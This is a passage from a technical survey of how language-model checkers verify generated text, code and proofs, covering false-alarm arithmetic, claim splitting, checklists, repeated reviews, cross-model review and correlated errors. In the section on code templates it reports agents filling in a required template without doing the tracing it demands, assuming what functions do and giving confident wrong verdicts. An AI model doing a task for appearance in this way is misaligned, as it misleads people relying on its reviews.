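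For factual text, the usual method is to split sentences into separate claims and look each one up. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) has a model work through each sentence in four stages. The model picks out the part that evidence could confirm or refute, replaces pronouns and vague references, notes relations such as cause or time, and writes out the separate claims. A search engine then fetches passages for each claim, and a checker decides whether the passages support it. A sentence passes only if all its claims are supported.

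Code is usually hard to check piece by piece, because the behaviour of one line can depend on another file. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) therefore divide the reasoning about the code into steps. Their agent compares two patches without running them, and must fill in a template. It states what each patch changes, traces every relevant test through both versions and predicts whether the test will pass. If it predicts different results for the two patches, it writes up the counterexample before giving its verdict. Ugare and Chandra call this "semi-formal" reasoning because it has the structure of a proof but uses ordinary language.

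### How false alarms add up

Suppose a checker wrongly flags a sound piece with probability $f$, and its mistakes on different pieces are independent. If one flag is enough to reject the output, the false-alarm rate for a correct output with $n$ pieces is

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

If a checker wrongly flags 2% of sound pieces, it will flag at least one piece in 33% of sound 20-piece outputs. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of sound pieces, the rate per output is 9.5%. To keep the rate per output at 5%, the checker can flag only about one sound piece in 390.

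If an output has one faulty piece, which the checker flags with probability $c$, the output passes only when the checker misses that piece and raises no false alarm on the others. This has probability $(1-c)(1-f)^{n-1}$. The table applies this formula to a generator that gets 10% of its outputs wrong, with one faulty piece in each wrong output. It compares a hypothetical whole-output check with two piecewise checks that flag 80% of faulty pieces.

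| | Whole-output check | 20 pieces, *f* = 2% | 20 pieces, *f* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 50% | 86% | 82% |
| Correct outputs rejected | 10% | 33% | 9.5% |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 5.8% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Both piecewise checks leave the same error rate in the accepted work, although one rejects more than three times as many correct outputs, because false alarms affect correct and wrong outputs about equally. Dividing the chance that a wrong output passes by the chance that a correct one does gives $(1-c)/(1-f)$, which doesn't contain $n$. The number of pieces therefore changes how many correct outputs are rejected but not the error rate in the accepted work, which depends on how well the checker judges a single piece. The extra rejections matter if a person has to look at every rejected output, or if the generator might rewrite a correct one and break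 it.

#### When mistakes cluster

In practice, a checker's mistakes on different pieces are rarely independent. For example, it may wrongly flag every step that uses an unusual notation. With 20 pieces and a 2% false-alarm rate per piece, the false-alarm rate for the whole output could be as low as 2%, if the checker flags either every piece or none, or as high as 40%, if it never flags two pieces of the same output.

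GPT-5's false alarms in Hard2Verify were strongly clustered. Its scores imply that it wrongly flagged at least 5.7% of the correct steps. Solutions average 9.3 steps, so if these mistakes were independent, it would have rejected at least 42% of the fully correct solutions, but it rejected only about 14%. Some of the false alarms must have been in solutions that were wrong anyway, where they didn't change the verdict.

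Missed errors can cluster too. If the checker misreads part of the request, it will misjudge every piece that depends on that part, and splitting the work into smaller pieces won't help.

#### When one flag isn't enough

A more tolerant rule is to reject an output only if the checker flags at least two pieces. In the example with a 2% false-alarm rate per piece, this cuts the false-alarm rate for the whole output from 33% to 6%. But it also cuts the catch rate from 86% to 27%, because the checker now rejects an output with one faulty piece only if it also flags a correct piece by mistake. The rule makes sense for a long report in which one error is tolerable, or for outputs whose errors tend to come in groups. It is a bad rule for proofs, since a single invalid step invalidates the proof.

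*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar trade-off by having models judge the same answer nine times. Rejecting an answer after a single objection caught 95% of the wrong answers but also rejected 69% of the correct ones. Requiring all nine judgements to be objections caught 35% of the wrong answers and rejected 5% of the correct ones. Judgements of the same answer are probably more correlated than judgements of different pieces, so the exact numbers wouldn't carry over to piece-by-piece checking.

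### Labelling every step

Pandit and colleagues tested whether labelling every step helps a checker find the first error in a solution. They gave 23 models two prompts. One asked for the number of the first faulty step, or −1 if there was none. The other asked for a label on every step, and the team took the first step labelled "no" as the model's answer. The table shows balanced F1 for six of the models.

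| Checker | Asked for the first error | Labelled every step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 45.2 | 33.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.3 | 11.9 |

Balanced F1 rose for 12 of the 23 models and fell for 11. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling makes a model check each step more closely, which helps only if the model judges steps well.

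Much of the change seems to have a simpler explanation, which is that models accept more correct solutions when they label every step. With either prompt, Gemini named the right step in about half of the flawed solutions, but it accepted 81% of the correct solutions when it labelled every step and 52% when asked for the first error. With labelling, Seed-OSS-36B accepted about 98% of the correct solutions instead of 88%, but it located only 20% of the first errors instead of 30%. Judging by their scores, the other four models in the table also accepted more correct solutions. Perhaps asking for the first error makes a model more likely to report one, even when the prompt allows it to answer that there is none. Labelling avoids this, which helps a checker that objects too often but harms one that already misses most errors.

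This is the opposite of what you would expect from the formula for false alarms. The formula assumes that the checker judges a piece equally well and equally strictly however the prompt is worded, which is clearly not true here. Pandit and colleagues advise testing both prompts on the particular model.

#### Steps that exist from the start

Thought-ICS, a method by Samanta and colleagues, has the generator write its reasoning one complete thought at a time, so each thought has a number and a clear boundary. If the final answer is wrong, the same model looks for the first faulty thought, and the system resumes from the thought before it. In the comparison condition, the model wrote its reasoning freely and had to quote the faulty passage.

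The team tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. With numbered thoughts, the models typically went back far enough to remove the first error 60–80% of the time, compared with only 30–45% with free-form reasoning. This matters because a fresh attempt was two to four times as likely to reach the right answer when it built on error-free text.

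A model could score perfectly on this measure by always choosing the first thought as the faulty one. The larger models didn't do this, and their choices centred on the thought identified in the reference. The reference is weaker than human labels, though, because it comes from three other models, which all agreed on the faulty thought only 51% of the time. When they disagreed, the team used the earliest thought that any of them chose. The tested models were also told that every answer was wrong, so the experiment can't show how often they would report errors in sound reasoning. It does suggest having the generator number its steps, a simple precaution that means the checker doesn't have to work out where each one ends.

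### Checklists

A checklist seems to help a weak checker more than a strong one. Dash and colleagues compared checklists with whole-output checks by using each as the reward for training a small model, Command R7B, to follow instructions. The whole-output reward depended on whether the checker approved or rejected the response, while the checklist reward was the share of questions the checker answered with "yes". They tested the trained model on IFEval, a set of requests whose requirements a conventional program can check. Command R7B scored 73.9% before training.

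| Checker that supplied the reward | Score after whole-output checks | Score after checklists |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 80.8% | 84.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 85.6% | 85.0% |

The smaller checker was clearly more useful with a checklist. With the larger checker, the difference was about three of IFEval's 541 requests, which is too small to mean much.

Dash and colleagues attribute the benefit to averaging, which reduces noise. If the checker's mistakes on six questions are independent, the variance of their average is a sixth of the variance of one answer. If each pair of mistakes has a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average is about 42% of that of one answer. A strong checker's verdicts are less noisy, so it has less to gain from averaging.

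The experiment measures the quality of a training signal, which isn't quite the same as the quality of a verdict. Because the reward is an average, a false alarm on one of six questions lowers it by a sixth, whereas a strict check would reject the response. Averaging also gives partial reward to responses that fail. A response about Paris that has three bullet points but includes the banned word "travel" would still get two-thirds of the full reward.

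The team also measured the checkers directly on responses from the untrained model:

| Checker | Correct items or responses accepted | Faulty ones caught |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B, whole response | 47.7% | 66.2% |
| gpt-oss-20B, single requirement | 87.3% | 71.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B, whole response | 55.2% | 70.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B, single requirement | 86.0% | 71.2% |

These rows aren't directly comparable, because a response can have several requirements. If the smaller checker had to approve three of them independently, it would accept about 67% of the correct responses. With five or six, it would lose its advantage over the whole-response check. The whole-response check is also at a disadvantage because it may judge things that the program that assigns the labels ignores. For example, if a prompt requests two science fiction books, the whole-response check might reject *1984* as political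 fiction, while the program looks only for two list items and the closing phrase.

#### The quality of the list

Even a perfect checker can't detect a violation of a requirement that isn't on its list. Dash and colleagues found that generated lists sometimes left out constraints, merged several into one question or added irrelevant ones, such as whether the response is engaging. After a shorter training run with gpt-oss-20B as the checker, Command R7B scored 85.9% with the true requirements and 82.4% with lists written by DeepSeek-R1. With lists it had written itself before training, it scored 75.1%, hardly better than with no training.

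Making the questions stricter can also increase disagreement with people. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) describes a system at the job site Indeed that checks generated text against documents such as résumés. Instead of single questions, the system now uses a sequence in which GPT-4.1-mini extracts the relevant claims, checks each one and combines the results. After this change, agreement with human labels rose by 0.2 to 10 percentage points on four criteria. On two others, where the new checks were stricter than the labels, agreement fell from 95.6% to 82.1% and from 100% to 91.4%.

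Qi and colleagues attribute the drops to outdated labels, and a review confirmed 67 such labels. But the two drops together correspond to about 105 extra disagreements, so the stricter checks may also have raised some false alarms.

#### Explaining first or judging first

Asking for more detail differs from dividing a check into pieces, and it can make the check less accurate. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models correct solutions to short programming exercises and asked whether the code met its description. The table shows how often the models wrongly rejected the code on one set of exercises, HumanEval.

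| Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 48% | 41% | 22% |
| Verdict, then explanation | 78% | 43% | 31% |
| Verdict, explanation, then a fix if needed | 89% | 47% | 33% |
| List the obligations, then check each one | 28% | 32% | 17% |
| Describe the code's behaviour, then compare it with the request | 15% | 26% | 22% |

The second and third prompts put the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced it. Just being asked to explain and repair the code seems to have made the models look for faults. The last two prompts put the analysis before the verdict and don't require a fix.

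Listing the obligations helped in seven of nine combinations of model and exercise set. The largest exception was GPT-4o on MBPP, another set of short exercises, where the false-alarm rate rose from 36% to 52%. Many MBPP descriptions are a single sentence, so a model that has to list edge cases and constraints may invent some.

These models are old. The test also used only correct programs, so it did not measure whether the prompts that reduced false alarms also made the models miss more errors.

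#### Comparing several answers

False alarms do less damage when a checklist is used to choose between candidate answers, because an unfair checklist question is likely to count against all of them. *FINEVERIFY* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to web research, where a question such as "Which novelist was born in a port, trained as a doctor and died before 40?" contains several conditions. A model splits the question into its conditions, searches for evidence on each one and labels it as supported, contradicted or not found. The candidate with the most supported conditions is chosen.

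When at least one of four candidates was right, GPT-5-mini chose correctly 90.7% of the time with this method and 87.1% of the time when it gave each candidate one overall score based on the evidence. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 94.1% and 92.0%. Choosing the answer the model had expressed most confidence in did almost as well, at 88.5% for GPT-5-mini and 92.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, so the gain from dividing the question was small.

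How missing evidence was counted mattered more. On one benchmark, GPT-5-mini's final accuracy was 60.5% when "not found" counted as a failure and 50.5% when it counted as support. The separate labels also make a verdict easier to inspect. Zhao and colleagues used them to find ten errors in a sample of 200 benchmark questions. Some of the errors were questions with more than one valid answer.

### Splitting text into claims

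A model can change a sentence's meaning when splitting it into separate claims. For example, a careless split of "The drug lowered blood pressure, but only in patients over 60" produces "The drug lowered blood pressure" and "The patients were over 60". A source that reports no effect in younger patients seems to contradict the first claim, although it supports the original sentence.

Magomere and colleagues list four requirements for splitting a sentence faithfully into claims. The sentence must imply every claim, and the claims together must cover everything in it that can be checked against evidence. Each claim must make sense by itself, so "She won it in 1911" has to become something like "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911". The claims should also be about as detailed as those the checker was trained to handle.

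The number of claims has a sweet spot. Magomere and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to split text, and compared it with three earlier methods on biographies and chatbot answers:

| Splitting method | Average number of claims | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 64.7% |
| Magomere and colleagues | 8.1 | 71.4% |
| VeriScore | 8.3 | 69.6% |
| FActScore | 22.9 | 64.3% |

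FActScore splits text too finely. Three of the researchers rated its claims without knowing which method had produced them, and found that the claims covered the text well but overlapped heavily. Some were trivial, such as a statement that 12 February 2025 is a date. Every redundant claim requires another search and adds another chance of a false alarm.

DyDecomp has the opposite problem, because it often leaves a long passage whole. It accepted 94% of accurate long answers from Microsoft Copilot but caught only 8% of inaccurate ones. An inaccurate answer usually contains many true statements, and a search based on the whole passage tends to find evidence for those. The new method caught 50% of the inaccurate answers but also rejected 39% of the accurate ones, so with about 30 claims per answer, it was only slightly better than guessing.

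DyDecomp used a larger splitting model and a different checker, and some of the FActScore results come from another team's experiment, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims.

For these long answers, Magomere and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the checker's scores and accepted the answer if the mean was above 0.5, rather than rejecting it after a single failed claim. A score near zero, which indicates a confident objection, lowers this mean far more than a moderately low score does. If 29 claims each score 0.95 and a thirtieth scores 0.2, the mean is 0.84 and the answer passes. If the thirtieth scores 0.01 instead, the mean is 0.23 and the answer fails.

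### Arguments that cite the code

Ugare and Chandra's template works best when the checker has a second patch to compare. In one of their examples, two patches for the web framework Django both print a year as two digits, and one calls `format(year, "04d")`. An agent without the template assumed this was Python's built-in function and judged the patches equivalent. With the template, the agent had to trace the call and found that the same file defines its own `format`, which expects a date and crashes when given a number.

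On 170 pairs of patches chosen to be difficult, the template raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.2% to 88.8%. Most of the gain came from equivalent pairs, where accuracy rose from 78% to 93%. On pairs that differed, it rose only from 78.6% to 82.9%. So the template mainly reduced how often the agent judged equivalent patches to be different. The agent also took nearly three times as many steps with the template, and Ugare and Chandra didn't test whether it would have done as well with the extra steps alone.

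In a second test, the agent compared 200 generated patches with the official fixes, and the template raised its accuracy from 87% to 93%. Such comparisons are useful for training models on problems with known solutions, but a reviewer of new code has no official fix to compare against.

Finding a fault without a second patch was harder. Ugare and Chandra gave the agent a failing test from a Java project and allowed it five guesses at the faulty lines. With the template, Opus 4.5 completely located 47.8% of 90 bugs, up from 43.3%, a difference of four bugs. Sonnet 4.5 fell from 31.1% to 30.0%, and its first guess became less accurate.

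The remaining mistakes show how an agent can fill in a template without doing the work it requires. Sometimes the agent assumed what a function does instead of tracing it, or guessed from its name when the source code was unavailable. Sometimes it found a real difference but dismissed it as irrelevant. In a separate test on questions about code, it traced five functions carefully but gave a confident wrong answer because it missed later code that handled the case.

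#### Enforcing the template

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, tested the template on a task closer to ordinary review. The agent was given one patch and the tests, and had to predict, without running anything, whether the patch would pass. They also built a stricter version in which ordinary software controls the process. The agent files its findings as separate records, and the software blocks a verdict until every required analysis cites an existing file and line. It also blocks approval if the agent has recorded that any test fails.

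The table gives the results for 128 patches, half of them wrong. The rates follow from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

| Checker | Method | Wrong patches caught | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | No template | 16% | 6% |
| GLM-5 | Template | 17% | 11% |
| GLM-5 | Enforced template | 44% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No template | 45% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Template | 44% | 6% |
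| Claude Opus 4.8 | Enforced template | 55% | 14% |

The template alone made almost no difference, but enforcing it helped GLM-5 considerably. With enforcement, Opus caught more errors but also raised more false alarms, so its Youden's J rose only from 0.39 to about 0.41. The results without enforcement come from single runs, and He and colleagues do not claim an effect for Opus on this task.

A citation is also limited evidence, because the software can confirm that the cited line exists but not that it supports the agent's claim. An agent could cite the comparison `a_start < b_end` from the earlier interval function and still wrongly claim that it handles touching intervals.

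### Errors that no piece contains

Checking facts separately can miss errors in how they relate. Suppose a report says that a bridge closed because an inspector found cracks. The bridge did close and an inspector did find cracks, but the city closed it for painting. A checker that looks up the two facts separately will approve both. Magomere and colleagues designed their method to keep such relations within a claim, but it handles one sentence at a time, and they acknowledge that it can miss relations that span several sentences.

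Checking a program one function at a time can miss conflicts between functions. In a booking program, one function might treat touching intervals as overlapping while another treats them as separate. If the request doesn't specify which is right, each function is acceptable by itself, but together they may show a room as free and then refuse the booking. A checker that goes through only the existing functions also misses absent ones, such as a function for cancelling a booking.

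Checking every pair of pieces would expose some contradictions, but the number of pairs grows quickly, and 20 pieces already make 190 pairs. If the checker wrongly flagged only 0.5% of pairs, and its mistakes were independent, it would reject 61% of correct outputs.

A single final pass over the whole output takes less compute. Suppose the checker has already judged 20 pieces, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% each, and the final pass catches half of the errors that lie between pieces but rejects 5% of correct outputs. Adding the final pass raises the overall false-alarm rate from 9.5% to about 14%. It also raises the catch rate for errors between pieces from 9.5%, which came only from false alarms on individual pieces, to about 55%.

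The final pass should start from the request so that it can detect that cancellation is missing, much as a list of medical facts exposed omissions in clinical notes. Recording each piece's assumptions during the earlier checks, such as how a function treats touching intervals, may help the final pass find contradictions. It can then compare short notes instead of rereading a long program, although it will miss any assumption that the notes leave out.

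There is little direct evidence on how much a final pass recovers. The closest comes from He and colleagues' system, which requires the agent to complete an audit before it can approve a patch. The agent has to recheck the test it is least sure about and account for any tests it hasn't traced. Together with a change that clears old search results from the agent's memory, the audit raised GLM-5's F1 score for rejecting bad patches from 0.38 to 0.54. Because the two changes were introduced together, the audit may account for only part of the gain. It also applies only to approvals, so rejecting a patch takes the agent less work than approving one.

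## Do longer reasoning, repeated checks or a second model help?

Besides dividing a check into pieces, a checker can spend more computing time on it by reasoning for longer, reading the same output several times or sharing the work with a second model. Longer reasoning clearly improved the checking of olympiad mathematics. Repeated checks catch more errors if a single objection is enough to reject the output, but they also raise more false alarms. A second model can find errors that the first one misses, though the benefit is limited because models tend to make the same mistakes.

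### Longer reasoning

Several models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much they write before answering. Pandit and colleagues varied this setting for three checkers that labelled every step in Hard2Verify. The table shows each checker's balanced F1.

| Checker | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.7 | 70.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | about 76 | 85.8 |

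Reasoning effort mattered more than size for the two gpt-oss models. They scored almost the same at low effort, and the smaller model at high effort beat the larger one at low effort by more than nine points.

Even at high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120B still missed about 38% of the faulty steps, judging by its scores. Longer reasoning also didn't reliably make models less lenient towards patches they had just written.

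### Repeated checks by the same model

Pandit and colleagues also tested whether many quick checks could replace one long one. They had gpt-oss-20B label each solution 32 times at low effort, drew random samples of 4 to 16 of these checks, and took a majority vote on each step. Voting was barely better than a single quick check and well below a single check at high effort. They suggest that a checker has to work through the steps in order, so one longer check helps more than several quick ones.

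Another explanation is that voting removes random mistakes, which differ from one reading to the next, but not mistakes that the model makes every time. Voting also lowers the chance of catching an error that the model notices in fewer than half of its readings. The table compares two rules for combining nine independent readings.

| | Flagged in one reading | Flagged by most of nine | Flagged by at least one of nine |
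|---|---|---|---|
| Each error noticed in 60% of readings | 60% | 73% | over 99% |
| 60% of errors always noticed, the rest never | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Each error noticed in 30% of readings | 30% | 10% | 96% |
| Correct outputs, each wrongly flagged in 5% of readings | 5% | almost 0% | 37% |

A majority vote therefore suits a checker that objects too often, but most weak checkers object too rarely. Rejecting after a single objection suits those better, but false alarms then add up across readings (last row), as they do across pieces. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes the same trade-off for repeated checks of proofs.

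#### One objection is enough

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested the single-objection rule on olympiad proofs. Majority voting again changed almost nothing, while the single-objection rule improved balanced F1 steadily as the number of readings grew. In the best version, the model reads the whole proof, then concentrates on each half, then on each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error.

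On 1,000 solutions that humans had graded, this method raised GPT-5-mini's catch rate from about 66% to 82% and its false-alarm rate from 8% to 15%. Per token, it improved GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 more than a higher reasoning effort did. Pandit and colleagues advised longer reasoning over repeated quick checks, perhaps because they combined the checks only by majority vote.

Some of the false alarms may have been justified. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that graders had labelled sound but GPT-5 had rejected with this method. They found a serious error in nine, a minor flaw in nine and no good reason for the rejection in two. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 rejections had no good reason. The team rechecked only proofs that the graders had passed, so the results can't be used to correct the catch rates. They do suggest that a strong model can work well with a stricter rule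 than a weak one can.

#### A second round of review

Repeated checks are less attractive when a person has to deal with every objection. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of work containing 150 planted errors. In some trials, the model then wrote questions about the work, a separate session answered them in the role of the author, and a new session reviewed the work again.

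| Reviews | Planted errors found | False alarms per piece |
|---|---|---|
| One | 52.9% | 5.2 |
| Two, the second with questions and answers | 60.7% | 8.5 |
| Two, the second starting from nothing | 62.0% | 9.7 |

The question-and-answer round raised false alarms by 62%. On average, it found 0.37 new errors per piece and added 3.24 false alarms, about nine for every new error. Song later summarised this as no improvement in recall, but recall rose by eight points in the original figures.

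Song attributes the false alarms to pressure to report something once the obvious errors are gone. The conversation was also a distraction. In one pilot case, three of the four new objections were about the author's answers rather than the work. An instruction to ignore the answers helped only a little.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose two models each catch 60% of errors, and an output fails if either objects. If their misses are independent, both miss an error 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so together they catch 84%. If they miss exactly the same errors, together they still catch only 60%. Between these extremes, with a miss rate of *m* for each model and a correlation of *ρ* between their misses, the pair catches

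$$1 - m^2 - \rho\,m(1-m).$$

A correlation of 0.5 gives 72%, so half of the benefit of independence is gone.

False alarms add up in the same way. If each model rejects 10% of correct outputs, the pair rejects 19% when the false alarms are independent and 10% when they coincide. Rejecting an output only when both models reject it lowers the false-alarm rate to 1% in the independent case, but the catch rate drops to 36%.

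A second checker also helps little if neither checker is good. In BOBA-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 caught at most 23% of the wrong implementations and Claude Opus 5 at most 11%. Together they would have missed about two-thirds even if there had been no overlap in what they caught.

### An experiment with outside reviewers

There is some reason to expect different models to have different blind spots, since Lu and colleagues found that verifier gain was largest across model families. Song tested the idea on planted errors in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, published in October 2026. The material was the same as in the earlier experiment: ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Each contained five planted errors, one of each type:

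- a wrong fact
- an internal contradiction
- a problem that would appear only in real use
- something that a reader could misunderstand
- a missing element.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the material, planted the errors and then reviewed the work in four ways. Three outside models each reviewed it with and without the original request. Each of these ten conditions had 90 sessions. The table gives averages per session, after exclusions.

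| Reviewer | Saw the request? | Errors found | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | No | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Claude, same conversation | Yes | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
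| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | Yes | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Claude, same conversation, second pass | Yes | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Only the F1 score in the last row differed significantly from that of Claude's fresh-session review without the request. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model, scored no higher than that review, so using a different model did not by itself improve checking.

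#### Pairs of reviews

A second model helped when Song combined reviews. One fresh-session review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh-session reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The 14-percentage-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 22 points. None of these reviews included the request.

Claude's best single review found 56 errors. A second review by Claude added 8 more, and one by GPT-5.4 added 29. But GPT-5.4's review found 64 errors in total, while Claude's other two reviews found only 37 and 29, so much of the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer.

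The fairer comparison is between the mixed pair and two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 pieces with usable sessions, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of four percentage points that was not significant. The experiment therefore supports adding a strong outside model to Claude's review, but it doesn't show whether the benefit comes from using a different model or a more capable one.

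The two models also tended to miss the same errors. Together they found 57% of the errors, whereas their separate results would predict about 64% if their misses were independent. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total by only 1.3 percentage points.

The best reviewer may depend on the material. On code, Claude's fresh-session review had the highest F1, at 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request. On the tutorials, all six outside conditions beat all four of Claude's. Outside models also raised false alarms. By a rough keyword classification, about 9% of these came from the reviewer's own knowledge, and most of those were claims that a tool or feature mentioned in the work didn't exist.

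#### How far to trust the figures

A program matched objections to planted errors by location and keywords. An objection to the right line could count as a catch even if it described a different problem. An objection to a real but unplanted flaw counted as a false alarm. The keywords were Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, which may have lowered Claude's score.

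The results depend heavily on the matching program. Claude's fresh-session reviews were credited with finding 53% of these errors in the first experiment and 27% in the second, and Song attributes the higher F1 in the first to an improved program. Neither percentage reliably estimates how many errors Claude noticed.

Song also excluded 14 failed sessions and one run of 30 same-conversation reviews. In that run, 92% of the descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the files, so they may not have come from the model. The remaining records of Claude's reviews have no raw output to check them against.

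The gain from using two different models did not appear in older data from another benchmark. On 649 faulty responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2, a mixed pair caught only 0.5 percentage points more than two checks by the same model, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Even models from different companies make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

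Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. Pairs of accurate models did too, even after the analysis controlled for company and, where known, architecture. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others.

Shared mistakes directly affect checking. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. It underrated stronger models because it sometimes marked their correct answers wrong.

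#### How many independent votes?

Correlation limits what a larger panel can achieve. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally reliable:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent judges a panel of nine models was worth. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between them was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

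The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with most of 100 human annotators. Many of the sentences are ambiguous, so some of the unanimous wrong answers may come from the models reading a sentence the same way rather than from real errors.

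Newer models' errors are even more strongly correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The errors of five small open models had a correlation of only 0.20.

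Extra judges with independent errors help only if they are also reasonably accurate. The errors of strong and weak models were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, and adding the five small models to six strong ones doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models alone, because the small models were right only 66% of the time. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%.

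These panels chose between answers or sorted sentences rather than searching a long document for errors. The correlations may be lower in a long document, because one reviewer can check a part that the other skimmed.

### When the reviewer rewrites the work

Developers often let the second model correct the code as well as judge it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. The reviewer, which couldn't run code, read the problem and a draft, then submitted either the draft or its own version.

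| Author | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after | Drafts repaired | Drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

A second model helped in one direction but did harm in the other. GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Claude's 10 failing drafts but broke 13 of the 106 that worked. In one case, it replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed the hidden tests. The reviewer always had to submit a complete program, which may have encouraged such rewrites.

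GPT-5.5 gained 15 passing programs by reviewing its own drafts and 21 when Claude reviewed them, so most of the gain didn't require a second model. GPT-5.5 had spent less than half as long as Claude on its first drafts, so the review may have helped partly by adding thinking time. Some repairs didn't involve semantic errors. In one, Claude only removed formatting marks that had prevented the program from running.

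A tiny pilot in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) points the other way. OpenAI's Codex raised an important point about 6 of 10 answers by Claude, while Claude did so for 2 of 10 by Codex. The two groups had different tasks, and another Claude model judged which points were important, so the results are weak evidence of which model reviews better. The pilot also exposed a practical danger, as its software had counted a review as complete even when the reviewer had received only 1% of the material.

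### Letting checkers debate

Checkers that exchange arguments could in principle correct one another, but they can also lose their independence. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three copies of one model, each with a different role, debated whether evidence supported a claim. Across six benchmarks, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points higher to 4.4 points lower than a single checker's. The panel was reliably better on two benchmarks and reliably worse on one. The single checker was a different variant of the model, so even the gains may not come from the debate. The second round of arguments added little new, and the three copies' errors were strongly correlated.

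Debate may also hide disagreement that would warn users to look more closely, such as a five-to-four split among independent checkers. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) finds that a single round of debate among judges of code correctness erases such disagreement. Users who want to know how doubtful a verdict is can therefore record each checker's vote before any discussion.

### Giving better checkers more weight

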